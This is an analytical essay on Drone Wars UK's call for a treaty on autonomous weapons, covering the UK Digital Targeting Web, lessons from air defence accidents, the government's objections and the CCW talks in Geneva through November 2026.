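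Drone Wars UK cited the American strike on the school in Minab as evidence from a real war. It quoted a Bloomberg investigation, which found that checking sites from an existing library of targets had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. This time officials had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days. The case shows how a large number of targets can leave people little time to check each one, even when they formally approve it. However, it concerns American forces and procedures, and Asgard's trial in Estonia was an exercise. The group has not shown that British operators approve targets without examining them.

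Chris Cole went further, telling Computer Weekly that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". "Inevitably" is too strong. In another of POST's examples, a radar picks up a suspected tank and the network alerts the commander that a drone is close enough to take a look. This quick second look could prevent a mistake. Army commanders decide whether to use the time saved for checking or for attacking more targets, and the army's stated aim is to become ten times more lethal.

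Some defence researchers share part of the group's concern. The UK Defence Journal quotes a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that warned against setting goals such as a certain number of targets in a certain time. The report said such goals could make forces more lethal but risked "excising the human perceptions, judgements, reactions and ingenuity" needed to win a war. In RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill recommended that armed forces balance speed with legal and ethical safeguards.

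### The Digital Targeting Web

Asgard is the army's part of the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence announced more than £1 billion for the web in 2025. Its *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, put £1.8 billion into the web over four years, to "drive speed in deciding how to degrade or destroy an identified target". *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) described this as additional money. Soldiers had already used the web with Asgard in an exercise in May 2026.

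General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped to write the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, told MPs that he preferred the name "digital kill web". He said that AI would manage the data, supervised by "clever people", and that the web would help to rank targets and assign them to weapons. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026), Sylvia judged that the project had strong foundations but that gaps remained in carrying it out. Sylvia's recommendations included balancing assurance with operational pace.

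The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out what the ministry wants from suppliers. The software must identify targets automatically and present them to users. In one scenario, AI ranks the targets and sends drones to keep watching them, while human operators check its output against the rules of engagement. The ministry also requires that humans "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this would leave the decisions to the machine. The scenario suggests that the ministry meant AI to assist and people to decide, but this is a strange mistake to leave in a requirement about human control.

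Another of the ministry's guiding principles for the web is "Assume automation; prove trust". Under this principle, processes should run at machine speed, but software should also be able to explain its results and records should be impossible to alter. Such records could help settle the argument about rubber-stamping by showing how long operators spent on each target and how often they rejected the software's recommendation. If the ministry published these figures, even only for exercises, outsiders could judge whether approval was more than a formality.

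On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation, disclosed ministry slides containing the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The phrase alone does not prove that software will approve strikes, because much of the Digital Targeting Web's work consists of moving and sorting data, which nobody needs to approve step by step. But it fits badly with the 2022 policy, in which the ministry's default was for people and machines to work together. If the phrase applied to attacks, people would step in only when something seemed wrong. That may suit a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea, but the web is also meant to find targets on land, where civilians may be close by.

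## Why does Drone Wars UK want a treaty, and why does the government refuse one?

The Ministry of Defence wrote the safeguards on British military AI and can change them. Drone Wars UK wants a treaty because it would set limits that a British government could not change by itself.

### What the group asks for

In 2018 Burt called on Britain to support a legal instrument to prevent the development, acquisition, deployment and use of fully autonomous weapons. He also wanted humans to control every attack and the government to report annually on the military AI research it funded. He noted that since 2015 Britain had declined to support moves towards a ban under the CCW.

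By 2023 the group had replaced the single ban with a mixture of bans and rules. The treaty that Burt described to the Lords would ban weapons that target people, such as anti-personnel sentry robots, and weapons that people cannot effectively control. Burt considered a weapon uncontrollable if nobody could explain how it worked, if it could set its own goals, or if its actions were too fast and complicated for a person to follow. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal as long as people kept meaningful control of them. Using a weapon outside human control would become a war crime.

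This proposal is more lenient than the first, since a weapon that selects and attacks missiles by itself could stay in service. But Burt also classed any weapon whose target profile comes from machine learning as uncontrollable. That would rule out a drone that had learned from examples to recognise tanks and attacked one by itself, even if its crew had confined it to a small area for ten minutes. The test of speed and complexity also seems to cover the automated air defences that Burt wanted to regulate, not ban. Burt gave no rule for deciding which weapons to ban and which to regulate, so negotiators would have to write one.

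The general approach has support well beyond the campaign. In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

Burt wanted a British AI law with no military exemption and a regulator independent of government to enforce it. The model was the European Union's AI Act, which was then still in draft, but the final version exempts systems used only for military purposes. Burt also proposed tighter controls on arms exports and a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists, and predicted that the government would not like any of these proposals.

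### Is existing law enough?

British ministers say that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Burt disagreed, arguing first that armed forces would use these weapons in ways the present law's drafters could not have imagined. Burt gave no example, and the duties to spare civilians and keep harm proportionate apply to new weapons too.

A better version of this argument is that the law requires a commander to judge whether an attack is proportionate, but does not specify how much the commander must know about where and when the weapon will strike. Suppose one commander sends a drone to search a valley for enemy vehicles for ten minutes, and another sends one for six hours. The second commander knows much less about who will be in the valley when the drone fires. Two governments could require very different levels of knowledge and both claim to obey the law. Burt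 wanted a treaty to settle "grey areas" like this.

Burt also argued that governments stretch the law to suit themselves. Speaking about targeted killing in 2009, Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, told the newspaper *Haaretz* that "if you do something for long enough, the world will accept it". Burt accused the United States, Israel, Russia and sometimes Britain of working this way, carrying out operations that broke with the usual reading of the law and justifying them afterwards. A state that gained an advantage from autonomous weapons could be expected to do the same.

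This is a reason to agree on rules before military practice becomes established. But a government that is willing to reinterpret the Geneva Conventions could also reinterpret a new treaty, or refuse to join it. The advantage of a new treaty would be its more specific rules. Lawyers would have less room to argue about whether a sentry robot was built to shoot people than about whether an attack was proportionate.

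### What the air defence accidents show

The group's evidence that human supervision can fail comes mainly from *Meaning-less Human Control*, its 2021 study with the University of Southern Denmark. Automated air defences have been in use for decades, so the study could draw on real accidents, while the rest of the debate relies largely on predictions. In 2023 Burt listed the best-known failures. Air defence crews shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 in 2020. Patriot missile batteries also attacked friendly aircraft twice during the 2003 war in Iraq.

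The three main causes Burt gave were the speed at which the systems operate, the complexity of their tasks, and the demands they place on their operators. As computers took over more of the work, operators went from running the system to watching it. They remained formally in command, but in Burt's view their control over each decision to fire became "increasingly meaningless".

One of the Patriot cases fits this account well. The system classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an incoming missile, the crew accepted the classification and fired, and both airmen died. Flight 655 fits less well because, by the group's own account in 2018, the automated system on the American warship read the airliner correctly and the crew misjudged it. The crew was under great pressure and had to make sense of a complicated system quickly, which supports what Burt said about speed and the demands on operators.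 But a crew that relied more on the system might not have fired.

A list of disasters also cannot show whether automation made such mistakes more common. To find out, researchers would have to compare automated air defences with older, manually operated ones, and count the correct decisions as well as the fatal ones.

The accidents show that having a person in command is not enough to prevent a terrible mistake. This weakens the ministry's assurance that there will be a human in the loop, but it would equally weaken a treaty that required only a human operator. Burt's proposal goes further by requiring the operator to understand both the weapon and the likely consequences of using it in that situation. It is unclear whether any crew could meet this standard with seconds to decide, and Burt admitted that meaningful control of such systems is "hard to implement".

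### The government's case

In December 2023 the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called for quick agreement on an international instrument to ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also proposed that Britain define a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with deadly force without further input from its operator.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers rejected the definition. They feared that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain types of weapon. With Russia at war in Ukraine, they called this "a threat to UK Defence interests, and at the worst possible time". They also expected hostile states to use legal agreements to hold Britain back while developing unsafe weapons themselves.

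Ministers argued that a new ban was unnecessary as well as dangerous, because humanitarian law applies to every technology and already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee. The ministry had earlier argued that a treaty's technical definitions would quickly go out of date and that norms and good practice would work better.

The fear of a ban is a candid reason for refusing to define "fully autonomous" weapons, but it doesn't bear on whether a definition is accurate. The refusal also leaves the government promising not to build weapons that it won't officially define.

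Ministers had a more substantial objection to the committee's definition, which depended on what a weapon could do, whatever controls its users placed on it. A ban based on that definition might cover a weapon just because its software would let it act autonomously, even if it never did. Ministers called this "an unacceptable constraint".

Drone Wars UK worries about the same potential because a government at war could drop a rule that makes such a weapon wait for approval. Ministers trust the controls to last, but the group expects governments to abandon them under pressure. Reports in May 2026 that ministers were reconsidering human control of targeting make this worry more reasonable. Still, a ban based only on a weapon's potential would cover many weapons that people do control. A treaty could avoid this by regulating how armed forces use a weapon, for example by limiting the area and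 time in which it may attack without approval.

The government also thought that more autonomy might be appropriate for an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system than in a complex urban environment. This is sensible as a general rule, but civilians can also be in danger away from cities. Flight 655 was over the Persian Gulf when the American warship shot it down.

Britain has supported some international texts. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on preventing autonomous weapons that, by their nature, cannot be used lawfully. That May it joined 51 other states in a statement on human responsibility. It also suggested an authoritative account of how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and agreed good practice. These proposals all build on existing law, but Burt wanted new prohibitions, including one on weapons that target people. Without that prohibition, a state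 might argue that it could use such weapons lawfully.

Drone Wars UK's comparison with encryption and with nuclear, biological and chemical technology shows that a state can restrict the military use of a technology while keeping the science. This addresses only part of the government's case, because ministers were mainly worried about losing a weapon that Russia would still have.

### From 87 states to a mandate in Geneva

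Burt told the Lords in 2023 that "a majority of nations (87)" supported negotiating a binding treaty, with 11 against and 36 undeclared. That was a majority of the 134 states counted, but fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. By September 2026 the number of supporters had risen to 130, a majority of nations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the project that monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots.

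These 130 states support a treaty in general terms but may disagree about its contents. Support is also less common among the states most involved in the talks. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often in Geneva in March 2026, including Britain, Automated Decision Research counted 13 that supported a binding treaty, eight that did not and five that had not declared a position.

The talks became more concrete after November 2023, when the CCW's members, including Britain, told their expert group to draft the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations.

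France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined Brazil, but Britain did not. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Richard Moyes (2025) of the group Article 36 contrasted this silence with a speech in which the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had warned that armed forces were using AI "without agreed rules". Moyes added that Britain had helped to lead a statement in New York that May praising the CCW as the best place for progress. He believed the statement was meant to stop states from taking the subject elsewhere. That is an inference about motive, but the 14 NATO members on Brazil's list show that belonging to the alliance did not prevent a state from joining.

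That November, the UK Government's *Working paper* (2025) praised the draft as the expert group's best opportunity to fulfil its mandate. It described the draft as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations" but did not mention negotiations. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025) records that an MP asked the same month whether the government supported negotiating a treaty in 2027. The minister, Stephen Doughty, replied that the CCW was the appropriate forum.

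Meanwhile, pressure was growing at the UN General Assembly. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW's members to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By the expert group's last session, in September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations (2026) transcript of a preparatory meeting.

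The members then had to decide what to do next at a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding document. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

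The CCW decides by consensus, so 98 supporters could not outvote the opponents. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The members agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They have two years for the work (Blick, 2026, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots*).

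The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. The mandate goes further than the one from 2023, because states will now draft an instrument and not just its elements. But it does not secure the treaty that Burt described, because the instrument may not be binding. The draft that Moyes discussed in 2025 also contained no ban on weapons that target people.

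The British government had given little sign of changing its policy before the conference. In October an MP asked how the government was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In an answer published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran listed a UN resolution, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty.

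### What could a treaty do without the major powers?

The campaign counts only about a dozen states that oppose a binding treaty, but they include the United States, Russia and Israel. According to Edwards, the United States argues that states can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly than a treaty, which would also create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also argues that autonomous functions can make weapons safer for civilians.

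A treaty could not stop these states from building whatever they liked, but if Britain joined, it could make the government's position that it has "no intention" of developing fully autonomous weapons legally binding. That would be a large gain for Drone Wars UK, whose main concern is British policy.

The government already accepts that a weapons treaty can be worthwhile without the largest military powers. Britain has joined the Mine Ban Convention of 1997, although the United States, Russia and China never have. In its 2025 working paper, the government called that convention and the treaty on cluster munitions a crucial part of humanitarian disarmament and promised to keep urging other states to join.

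But the landmine treaty's recent history also supports ministers' fears. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia, which had kept its mines. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons might come under similar pressure. Jamming the radio link can disable a drone that needs approval for each attack, while one that selects its own targets can carry on. Britain would give up a military advantage if it accepted Burt's ban on target profiles made by machine learning and Russia did not.

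Compliance would also be harder to check than with landmines. An inspector can recognise a mine, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that determines whether they need permission to fire. Treaty members would need other evidence, such as secure records of who approved each attack, and would have to let outsiders examine it.
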